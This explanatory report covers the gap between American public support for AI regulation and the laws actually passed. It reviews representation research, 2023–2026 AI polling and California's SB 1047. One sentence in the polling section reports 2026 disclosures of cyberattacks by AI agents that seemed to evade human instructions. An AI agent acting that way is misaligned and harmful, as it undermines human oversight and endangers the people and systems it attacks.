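# The gap between public support for AI regulation and the policy actually enacted

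## What the gap is and how often majorities get the laws they want

The gap is the difference between the artificial intelligence (AI) policy that most Americans want and the statutes, executive orders and agency rules that govern how companies build, sell and use AI systems. For years pollsters have found that large majorities of Americans, Republicans as well as Democrats, want safety rules for AI and slower development of it. Congress has passed no general AI statute in that time. Some states have passed AI laws, but the strongest state bills were vetoed, lost provisions before passage or were threatened with federal override.

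Whether the gap is unusual depends on how often policies that most people favour become law. Political scientists have long compared polls with laws on subjects such as abortion, taxes and health care, and their results provide a base rate for AI.

### Who makes the rules

State and federal governments both write AI rules. In each state, the legislature passes bills and the governor signs or vetoes them. Congress passes federal statutes, which need the president's signature or, after a veto, a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The president can also issue executive orders, which direct federal agencies but do not have the standing of a statute.

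Under preemption, federal law displaces state law on the same matter, and Congress decides how far this goes. Floor preemption displaces only weaker state laws, while a broader clause can remove stricter ones too. Congress could therefore widen the gap between policy and what the majority wants by passing a weak AI law that displaces stronger state laws.

### Congruence, responsiveness and lag

People who complain that government ignores the public on AI may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

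Congruence is whether the policy in force matches what a majority says it wants, which for a single proposal is a yes-or-no question. Responsiveness is whether policy moves when opinion moves, even if the two never fully match. Researchers usually model responsiveness with a linear equation, policy = α + β × preferences + error. The slope β measures how much the chance of adoption rises with each step in public support, and the constant α shows whether government does more or less than people ask for overall.

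Policy can respond to public opinion without matching it. Suppose 55 percent of residents favour a safety-testing law in each state of one group and 75 percent in each state of another, and that 10 percent of the states in the first group and 40 percent in the second adopt it. Policy responds to opinion, since states with more support adopt the law more often. Yet most states in both groups still lack a law that most of their residents want, so congruence is poor.

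Lag means that policy follows opinion after a delay. Lag and refusal look the same in a single year, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. The best-known American dataset, described below, counts a proposal as a success only if the change came within four years of the survey. By that rule, a question first asked in mid-2023 stays open until mid-2027, so it is still too early to score much of the record on AI.

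### The base rate

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, analysed 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific policy change. For each question, they estimated support among Americans at the 50th and 90th income percentiles, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the change took place within four years. Government made only about 43 percent of the changes favoured by 80 percent of the public, and about 30 percent of those favoured by a narrow majority.

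Bashir (2015) reanalysed the same data and found that the government adopted 588 of the 1,779 proposals, or one in three. It adopted 23 percent of the changes that neither middle-income nor affluent people favoured, and 47 percent of those that at least 80 percent of middle-income people favoured. Overwhelming support thus roughly doubled a proposal's chances, but proposals with that support still failed more often than they passed.

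State governments do not do much better. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) used national surveys to estimate opinion in each state on 39 policies in eight areas, including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education, and compared the estimates with state law. States were much more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but policy matched majority opinion only about half the time. Both responsiveness and agreement with the majority were higher on more salient issues, which are those that voters weigh more heavily when judging politicians. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a later study of seven salient health and immigration policies, confirmed the deficit with newer data and found some improvement. After controlling for past policy, it also found that states were more likely to change their laws to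 match opinion when majorities were lopsided.

Half is a low score, because deciding every yes-or-no question by coin toss would produce the same result. In *Popular Control of Public Policy*, Matsusaka found that on ten high-profile issues across the 50 states, the law matched the majority's choice 59 percent of the time, nine points above chance. His more recent work examines how individual legislators vote. In some states, citizens can collect signatures to force a popular vote on a law the legislature has just passed, and the results show what each district wanted without a poll. Matsusaka (2024) gathered 32 such laws in nine states, with 4,094 roll-call votes. In the published version, Matsusaka (2025) reports that legislators voted with the majority in their district 66 percent of the time. The sample includes only laws that passed and then provoked a petition, so it may not represent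 ordinary bills. It also excludes popular bills that never reached a vote, which are the usual complaint about AI.

For AI, the adoption rate is a better measure than the congruence rate. Most AI proposals would require government to do something new, and a system that is slow to act will disappoint their supporters more often than people who want things left alone. Based on the record from 1981 to 2002, the failure of any one AI proposal with 80 percent support would be unsurprising. Several failures would be stronger evidence that AI proposals do unusually badly. If five such proposals each had a 45 percent chance of adoption and their fates were independent, all five would fail about one time in twenty. But AI bills come before the same Congress and meet many of the same opponents, so their fates are linked and several defeats are weaker evidence than this calculation implies. The 1981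 to 2002 figures may also overstate the chances of AI proposals, because survey organisations tend to ask about proposals that are already prominent, whereas AI pollsters often ask about ideas that no legislator has yet put into a bill.

### Whose opinion counts

Gilens and Page also made a stronger and more famous claim than the 43 percent figure. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, and get what they want mainly when richer people want it too. Middle-income opinion, affluent opinion and the positions of interest groups each predicted policy when taken alone. With all three in one regression, the coefficient for middle-income opinion fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while affluent opinion kept a coefficient of 0.76 and interest groups 0.56. Journalists called the result proof of oligarchy. If Gilens and Page are right, wide public support for AI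 rules would do little by itself to get them enacted.

A weak point in Gilens and Page's analysis is that middle-income and affluent people rarely disagree. Across the dataset, the correlation between their views is 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. Regression separates the influence of two variables using cases where they differ, and this dataset has few. Bashir tested how misleading the results could be by running the same kind of regression on simulated data with the same correlations and a known influence for middle-income opinion. When the true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the regression still estimated practically zero in over 20 percent of trials. He also noted that the full model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with claims that the affluent dominate policy.

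A simpler check is to count who wins when the middle and the rich disagree. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of both groups were on the same side of 1,594 proposals, or 89.6 percent. On the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle 87, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the rich favoured, but only 26 percent of those that only the middle favoured. In 67 of the middle's 87 wins, the government did not adopt a change that the middle opposed. This matters for AI because the majority wants regulation and its opponents only need to block it.

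Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, found that even where the middle and the rich diverge, policy ends up about where it would if politicians heeded only the middle. This is because a proposal that one group likes much more than the other is often still popular, or unpopular, with both. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that the affluent were twice as likely to see changes they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this result came from 5.1 percent of the data and amounted to about 20 different outcomes over more than two decades.

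To get around the correlation between rich and poor preferences, Gilens had also run his analysis on only the proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten points. The newest reply, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness* (Enns 2026), showed that this step mixes proposals the affluent like more with proposals the poor like more. Within each set, adoption rises as support among the poor rises. But at any given level of support among the poor, the proposals the affluent like more pass more often, and support among the poor tends to be lower for these proposals. Pooling the two sets therefore turns two rising lines into a flat one, an instance of Simpson's paradox. Enns then simulated 1,000 datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence and applied Gilens's procedure to them. It returned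 coefficients of 0.49 for the rich and −0.01 for the poor, almost the same as the 0.46 and 0.02 that Gilens had found in the real data.

Enns does not claim to have shown that government responds equally to everyone. When he simulated a world in which only the rich had influence, his corrected procedure wrongly showed the poor having influence too. The data cannot settle how influence is divided between income groups. For the public as a whole, Enns found that general opinion and business interest groups both predicted policy, with coefficients of 3.11 and 2.37 that do not differ reliably from each other. Using other data, Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019) examined 49 Senate votes between 2001 and 2015 in *The Party or the Purse?* They also judged the influence of the affluent to be overstated, once they considered partisan bias alongside it.

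Public opinion has some influence on policy, so the oligarchy reading is not a reason to dismiss polls on AI. Organised business also has influence, according to both the critics' figures and the original ones. These studies don't measure how much influence the very rich, such as technology billionaires, have over legislation. The "affluent" in the dataset are families at the 90th percentile of income, which was just over $155,000 in 2022. Enns notes that two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn that much.

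### Demand that falls once policy moves

All these studies treat opinion as fixed, but Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) proposed that it reacts to what government does. In his model, people have a preferred level of policy, P*, and observe roughly the actual level, P. When pollsters ask whether they want more or less, their answers reflect the difference, R = P* − P. When government does more, R falls, much as a thermostat turns off the heat once the room is warm. Wlezien tested this on American views of public spending and found that demand for more spending tended to drop after budgets rose, most clearly on defence.

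The thermostat model predicts a large majority for "more regulation" of AI when there is hardly any, even if people's preferred level (P*) is modest. If demand rises while the law stays the same, P* must have risen, perhaps because AI systems have become more capable or more visible. If support for further rules drops after a state passes its first AI law, the reason may only be that some people got what they had asked for, so the drop does not prove that the earlier support was shallow. However, the model assumes that the public notices policy, and few voters follow AI bills closely enough to do so. It also applies best to questions about whether there should be more or less regulation. Support for one specific measure, such as mandatory testing, need not fall once the measure is law.

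### Why the gap matters for AI

One reassuring argument about advanced AI is that democratic backlash will limit it. As companies and governments hand more work and decisions to AI systems, the people who lose jobs or a say in things will object, elect politicians who agree with them, and get limits enacted before the handover goes too far. This argument requires the public to object and those objections to become law. The gap between public support and enacted policy is evidence about the second step, which the base rate supports only moderately. Even when 80 percent of the public supports a policy change, it is enacted within four years in fewer than half of cases. Public pressure is therefore a real check on AI, but a slow one for a technology whose capabilities change within months.

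In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states heed their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes on their labour and for staff in offices and armies. If AI systems did most of that work, and most revenue came from taxing AI companies, a government could keep holding elections while having less and less reason to act on what voters wanted. Today's gap cannot test this claim, because it shows how often majorities get the laws they want while American governments still depend on their citizens for nearly all of these things.

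## What Americans tell pollsters about AI rules, and how firm the answers are

Polls on AI regulation measure three separate demands. Many people want the government to regulate AI but have no particular rule in mind. Many favour a specific rule, such as safety tests before a company releases a model, and many want companies to develop AI more slowly. Campaigners and journalists often cite a poll on one demand as evidence of another, but a person can hold one view without the others. For example, someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may doubt that the government could do anything useful about it, and may oppose every bill meant to slow it down.

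Pollsters also recruit people in different ways. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from a list of addresses or voters, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. For an opt-in sample, the pollster surveys people who have signed up to take online surveys, then weights their answers so the sample matches the population on age, education and similar traits. Opt-in samples are cheaper, but weighting cannot correct for traits the pollster did not measure.

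### Rules in general

In 2025 Gallup surveyed American adults with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group concerned with American technological leadership. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to keep safety and data security rules in place, even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Nine percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Support for keeping the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents. Ninety-seven percent agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but Gallup did not ask which rules. Gallup and SCSP surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. The summary page, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), reports that AI use rose, trust stayed flat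 and optimism about jobs fell, but it gives no new figure for the choice between rules and speed.

Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters, randomly sampled from the national voter file, on 15–18 May 2026 what AI regulation should put first. Eighty percent chose protecting the public interest and 19 percent chose promoting innovation. Republicans (77 percent) were nearly as likely as Democrats (83 percent) to choose the public interest. Responses differed more by age, with 66 percent of voters under 30 choosing the public interest, compared with 88 percent of those aged 65 or over.

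Other pollsters ask whether the government is doing enough. The share of adults who told Quinnipiac University (2026) that it was not rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a probability panel, each with about 1,300 adults. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65 percent in February and March and 68 percent in June and July, a rise within the margin of error. Only 8 percent said "too much" in each wave. In the summer, 58 percent of Republicans and 80 percent of Democrats said "too little." Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 68 percent of respondents to an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted the government to regulate AI for public safety and 61 percent for economic stability.

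It is hard to say how much this demand has grown since 2023. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), who reviewed the surveys in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, knew of no comprehensive long-running American tracker. One survey series they cite puts American support for AI regulation at 57 percent in 2020 and 66 percent in 2022. Worry is easier to track. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, in the months after the release of ChatGPT. The rise then slowed. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. Congress passed no general AI statute in these years, so in the thermostat model any growth in demand would mean that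 the public's preferred level of regulation had risen.

### Specific rules

The Program for Public Consultation (PPC) at the University of Maryland has the most detailed recent figures on particular proposals, and it has asked about several of them twice. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults from July and August 2025. A July 2026 release (Program for Public Consultation, 2026) gives national results from 2,509 adults surveyed in February, along with results from 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. Both national samples came from opt-in panels. The table shows the percentage in favour of each proposal. A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that passes for real.

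| Proposal | 2025: all | Rep. | Dem. | 2026: all | Rep. | Dem. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before release of AI that makes critical decisions | 79 | 84 | 81 | 78 | 78 | 82 |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 78 | 82 | 78 | 74 | 73 | 77 |
| Labels on deepfakes | 80 | 83 | 81 | 86 | 89 | 88 |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80 | 83 | 78 | 82 | 85 | 83 |
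| Treaty banning weapons that fire without human command | 74 | 75 | 77 | 79 | 81 | 82 |
| New federal agency for AI | not reported | | | 80 | 79 | 85 |
| Treaty to regulate large-scale AI | not reported | | | 77 | 78 | 82 |

Overall support for tests barely changed and support for audits slipped, but Republican support fell by six points for tests and nine for audits, while Democratic support hardly changed. The party subgroups are smaller than the full samples, so this is only weak evidence that Republicans are becoming less supportive of government checks on AI. Republican support for rules on deepfakes grew.

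The 78 percent support for tests before release applies to programs that decide things like insurance claims, loans and job applications. PPC did not ask about testing the most capable general-purpose models for catastrophic risks, which the best-known state bills would require. Support for that is somewhat lower. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that advocates regulation, found 68 percent favoured a formal government review before the most advanced models go on wide release, including 64 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) reports that in a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 72 percent in each party supported mandatory safety tests before release, and 88 percent of Democrats and 83 percent of Republicans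 supported a guaranteed off switch.

Support for testing also varies with who would run the tests. Gallup let respondents pick more than one tester, and 72 percent picked independent experts, 48 percent the government and 37 percent each company. PPC's respondents could only accept or reject a government test, and more than three-quarters accepted it. Many people apparently accept government testing when it is the only option but would prefer another tester.

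### Slower development

AP-NORC, the polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on 24–28 September 2026. It found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

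Three other polls earlier in the year also found that most respondents thought AI was moving too fast. In January, about six in ten registered voters told Fox News (2026) that the use of AI was moving too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 63 percent of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and 16 percent were not sure. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent said so in an Economist/YouGov poll in May. Each organisation used its own wording, so the four results do not form a trend, and they provide no baseline for 2023.

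Undecided people seem to drift to the middle when they have to choose, so the majority for "too fast" does not depend on them. AP-NORC's three answers add up to almost 100 percent, which leaves no room for a "not sure" group. Its "too fast" share is about the same as Pew's, but its "about right" share is eight points higher and its "too slow" share is six points higher.

The summer's news also seems to have changed public opinion little. In 2026 AI companies disclosed cyberattacks by AI agents that seemed to evade human instructions, as the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) noted in its October poll of Georgia voters, and some company leaders called for a slowdown. But AP-NORC's late-September figure is only one point away from Pew's February figure.

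People can think AI companies are moving too fast without supporting a law to slow them down. Few pollsters ask whether the government should slow AI down, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, did. It reports that 73 percent of adults favour slow, heavily regulated development and that 64 percent want an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute chose this wording, and its description of the pause includes a reason to favour it.

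### Agreement that costs nothing

Acquiescence bias is the tendency of survey respondents to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. It raises the share who agree when a poll asks whether people agree with a single statement. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. AI could have both kinds of outcome, so these answers do not prove that people agreed without thinking. But a pollster who had asked only about valuable outcomes could have reported that most Americans were hopeful.

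Some early evidence on AI has this weakness. Dreksler and colleagues cite a July 2023 poll in which 82 percent of voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry. The usual remedy is to make people choose between opposite answers, as Gallup, Fox News, Annenberg and AP-NORC did in the questions above. The majorities persisted with this format. In Annenberg's summer wave, more than eight times as many people said there was too little regulation as said there was too much.

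Another weakness is that some questions offer more safety without mentioning a tradeoff, and nearly everyone will say yes to that. Gallup did mention a tradeoff, slower development, but about two-thirds of Americans think AI is already moving too fast. For them, slower development is another benefit, so Gallup's 80 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. The same is true of a 2025 Axios Harris poll, reported in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025), in which 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right even if progress slowed.

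Losing ground to China matters more to the public, since 79 percent of Gallup's respondents said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development that manages risks and "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China". Balara reports that eight in ten chose careful development. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked people about AI policy before and after they considered the possibility of China leading in AI. The share who wanted policies to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33 percent, while half still preferred limits. The argument about China persuades some people, but neither of these last two polls found a majority for speed.

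Americans have told these pollsters that they would accept slower AI development and some risk of falling behind. None of the pollsters gave a cost in dollars or asked whether people would accept a higher tax or the loss of a local employer.

### Rival polls on one California bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Before the veto, supporters and opponents each circulated polls that seemed to show the public agreed with them.

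AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) polled 1,000 Californians about the bill on 9 July, giving them a description followed by arguments from both sides. A month later the polling firm Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters in the state. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), the memo reporting the results, does not name a client, and the California Chamber of Commerce promoted the findings as the legislature prepared its final votes. In September, YouGov surveyed 1,136 registered voters nationwide for Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, which published the results as *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024).

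Two later polls were written by people with less of a stake in a particular result. After critics objected to AIPI's earlier surveys, its director wrote new questions with Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of regulating AI. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports how 1,018 likely California voters answered them. Political scientists at three universities asked about the bill in a general election survey of 1,685 likely voters, published as USC's *State poll* (2024).

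| Poll (2024) | What respondents read about the bill | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Safety tests, liability for catastrophic harm, arguments from both sides | 59 | 20 | 22 |
| Rosenblatt, August | A new state agency, large fines on small startups, companies might leave; no argument in favour | 28 | 46 | 26 |
| Economic Security Project Action, September (national) | Tests and safeguards against attacks on power grids and biological weapons; no argument against | 78 | 12 | 10 |
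| AIPI with Ball, September | Safety protocols, audits, a state board, lawsuits, arguments from both sides | 62 | 25 | 13 |
| USC, September | A bill requiring developers of advanced AI to adopt safety measures | 57 | 15 | 28 |

Support ranges from 28 to 78 percent, and the two extremes come from the two polls that presented only one side. YouGov told respondents that the bill could prevent attacks on the banking system and the power grid, and included no opposing arguments. Bold Decision first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, then that small startups could pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". Its question did not mention safety, testing or catastrophe, so opposition to the bill in that poll does not show opposition to safety testing.

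The other three polls put support at 57 to 62 percent and opposition at 15 to 25 percent, so probably about six in ten Californians favoured the bill after hearing a short description of it. Support was 16 to 21 points higher than that when respondents heard only the case in favour, and about 30 points lower when they heard only the case against. The first comparison is rough because the YouGov sample was national.

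Most respondents had probably not thought about the bill before the pollster described it, so many of these answers were opinions formed on the spot from that description. Some held those opinions loosely. In the July AIPI poll, 59 percent supported the bill, but when the same sample was then asked whether their legislators should vote for it, only 47 percent said yes, and the share who were unsure rose from 22 to 38 percent. Support also depended on the provision. Seventy-three percent wanted models to have an emergency shutdown, but only 53 percent wanted the new state office that would enforce the law, with 34 percent unsure.

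In the poll that AIPI and Ball wrote together, voters supported the bill by 37 points. When asked which side's arguments they agreed with more, they favoured the supporters' arguments by 26 points. After the pollster named prominent people and organisations on each side, the lead fell to 15 points, 48 to 33 percent. The questions differ, so the shrinking lead is not a clean measure of persuasion, but it suggests that a bill's supporters lose some of their advantage as voters hear more about who opposes it, as happens in a real campaign.

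YouGov's last question asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, with no "not sure" option. Eighty percent said sign and 20 percent said reject. Support was only two points higher than before, while opposition was eight points higher. If no one who had already taken a side switched, most of the undecided people opposed the bill, even after reading an account written by its supporters.

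### Opinions after a briefing

PPC's method tests opinions harder than an ordinary poll does because respondents must consider objections before they answer. In what PPC calls a public consultation survey, people read a short briefing on a proposal, then arguments for and against it, and then make a recommendation. Experts from each side of the debate review the text beforehand to check that the briefing is balanced and the arguments are the strongest each side makes. This addresses one-sided wording and gives people who have never thought about the subject a basis for their answers.

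PPC applied the full procedure to AI in its 2025 survey. The University of Maryland (2025) reported that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but bipartisan majorities still favoured the proposals. Steven Kull, the programme's director, concluded that the public is wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". The 79 percent support for government tests is therefore firmer than the same figure would be from a one-line question. It is also 20 points higher than support for SB 1047 in AIPI's July poll, whose respondents also read opposing arguments. This is probably because the tests apply to decisions people can picture, such as a refused loan, while SB 1047 dealt with disasters that have not happened.

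The method has limits. PPC described its preventative approach to respondents as "similar to how the government requires testing new drugs", a familiar comparison that probably raised support for the proposals. Its samples came from opt-in panels with response rates below 10 percent. The July 2026 release says the programme generally uses public consultation, but reports only the proposals and the final answers. PPC also chose its 2026 topics because earlier surveys had found agreement between the parties on them, so the results cannot show how common such agreement is across AI policy. Consultation surveys also measure what people think after a fair briefing on the issue, which few voters get.

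### Choosing between whole proposals

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 across Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, including 2,012 Americans. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals that differed in several features at once. One proposal might promote innovation, leave enforcement to technology firms and apply nationally, while the other might protect public safety under government authority and apply internationally. The researchers varied the features at random to measure how much each one raised or lowered the chance that people chose a proposal.

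This design avoids acquiescence, because there is no single statement to agree with. It also makes it harder for people to give the respectable answer, since any one choice could reflect several features. Across all seven countries, people were still 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as those for the other two features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms, but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

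The 12-point gap isn't directly comparable to Gallup's 80 to 9 because the scales differ. In a conjoint experiment, each choice also reflects the proposal's other features and a good deal of noise, so the gap shows how much weight safety carries, not how many people want it. A 12-point gap around an even split means that people chose safety-first proposals roughly 56 percent of the time and innovation-first ones 44 percent. Safety matters more than any other feature tested, but not enough for people to accept any package with that label.

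Lundgren and Tallberg also compared people with high education, high income and managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This elite group favored safety over innovation less strongly, and government authority more strongly, but both groups had the same broad preferences. A larger difference would have helped explain the gap between public opinion and policy on AI, since policy may follow affluent opinion more closely.

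### Where support splits

Some of the majorities for specific policies are soft, as questions about working with other countries show. PPC found 77 percent in favour of the United States working with other nations on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, with large majorities in both parties. But when Fox News asked voters in May 2026 to choose between coordinating with other countries on regulation and acting independently, they split 51 to 49 percent, with six in ten Democrats for coordination and six in ten Republicans against. Dreksler and colleagues report that in July 2023, after reading arguments for each, 41 percent of voters preferred international rules and 24 percent preferred national ones. A treaty is popular when the alternative is nothing, but it has no clear majority when the alternative is an American rule. The conjoint result for the United States is consistent with this.

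Americans also want AI rules but do not trust the government to write them. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that the share of adults with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62 percent in 2024 to 67 percent in February 2026. Over the same period, the share fell from 70 to 61 percent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 percent among Democrats, a swing that matches the change of president in January 2025. When AP-NORC asked which party would do a better job on AI, 23 percent of adults chose the Democrats, 21 percent the Republicans and 39 percent neither.

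Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent the states, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. When Annenberg asked only whether the federal government or the states should lead, 52 percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states, and 33 percent were unsure. Most people do seem to dislike one level of government stopping the other from regulating. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 73 percent wanted both to regulate.

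Republicans and Democrats differ least when a pollster describes a rule and most when the question touches on the record of those in office. In PPC's 2026 survey, they were never more than six points apart on the rules described, but they were 22 points apart on whether the government has done too little and on whether AI is developing too fast. An actual bill can also divide them. In AIPI's July 2024 poll, 71 percent of Democrats and 44 percent of Republicans supported SB 1047, although 66 percent of the Republicans polled supported requiring safety measures for advanced models. Bipartisan support for a measure in a survey may therefore not last once one party's legislators sponsor it.

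### Which demands survive

About two-thirds to four-fifths of Americans, including majorities in both parties, want some government regulation of AI, whether the pollster offers opposite answers, names a cost or uses a conjoint design. People also seem to hold steady views on AI more broadly. Annenberg re-interviewed 1,241 people after about four months and compared their answers using a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if the earlier answers don't help predict the later ones. The correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country, almost the same as the 0.66 for how often people used AI, a question about their own behaviour. Annenberg did not publish a correlation for the question on regulation. Support for regulation in general gives legislators little guidance, however, because either a strict licensing system or a mild disclosure rule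 would satisfy it.

Among specific rules, Americans most firmly support government tests and audits of AI that makes decisions about people's lives. About 78 percent still supported those proposals after reading the case against them. A smaller and less settled majority, around 60 percent when voters hear both sides, supports safety requirements for the most powerful models. No reliable majority prefers international rules to American ones.

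Many Americans believe AI is developing too fast, and that belief has held steady through 2026. The evidence that they want the government to impose a slowdown is weaker and comes largely from advocacy polling. When people consider China, half still want limits, while a third want AI developed as quickly as possible.

These differences affect how surprising the gap is. In Gilens and Page's data, policy changes backed by a narrow majority failed even more often than those backed by 80 percent of the public. A frontier AI bill with 60 percent support is closer to a narrow majority, so its defeat would be the usual result, even though polls with a friendlier question would put its support near 80 percent.

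## State laws: the veto of California's SB 1047 and what passed afterwards

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, although about six in ten Californians supported it in the most balanced polls. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same author, which lawmakers in New York and Illinois then used as a model.

### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, the California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if training it took more than 10^26 computing operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned, or adapted, a covered model had the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Most start-ups that build products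 on other companies' models spend far less than that.

The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

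SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the company's tests and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company would also have had to publish a redacted copy.

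The bill would have required developers, before releasing a covered model, to assess whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The strictest clause would have banned developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

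The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. For a first violation, the maximum fine was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations it was 30 percent. Fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also ask a court for damages or for an order to stop a violation.

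A disaster alone would not have proved that a developer had broken its duty of reasonable care. Courts would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar developers.

### Amendments, supporters and opponents

Wiener called the bill a "commonsense measure" that would write into law commitments the large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. The bill's co-sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group; and Economic Security California Action. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, supported it, as did Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI.

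OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate the safety of frontier models. Other opponents feared that if developers could be liable for what others did with their model weights, they would stop publishing them. Weights are the trained parameters that let anyone run or modify a model.

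LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions from June, July and August. The August changes were the most important, and several followed suggestions from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lawmakers replaced a proposed regulatory division with a nine-member board inside an existing agency. They removed perjury charges for false statements to the state and limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before any harm occurred. They also changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", which is easier to meet. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI remained opposed.

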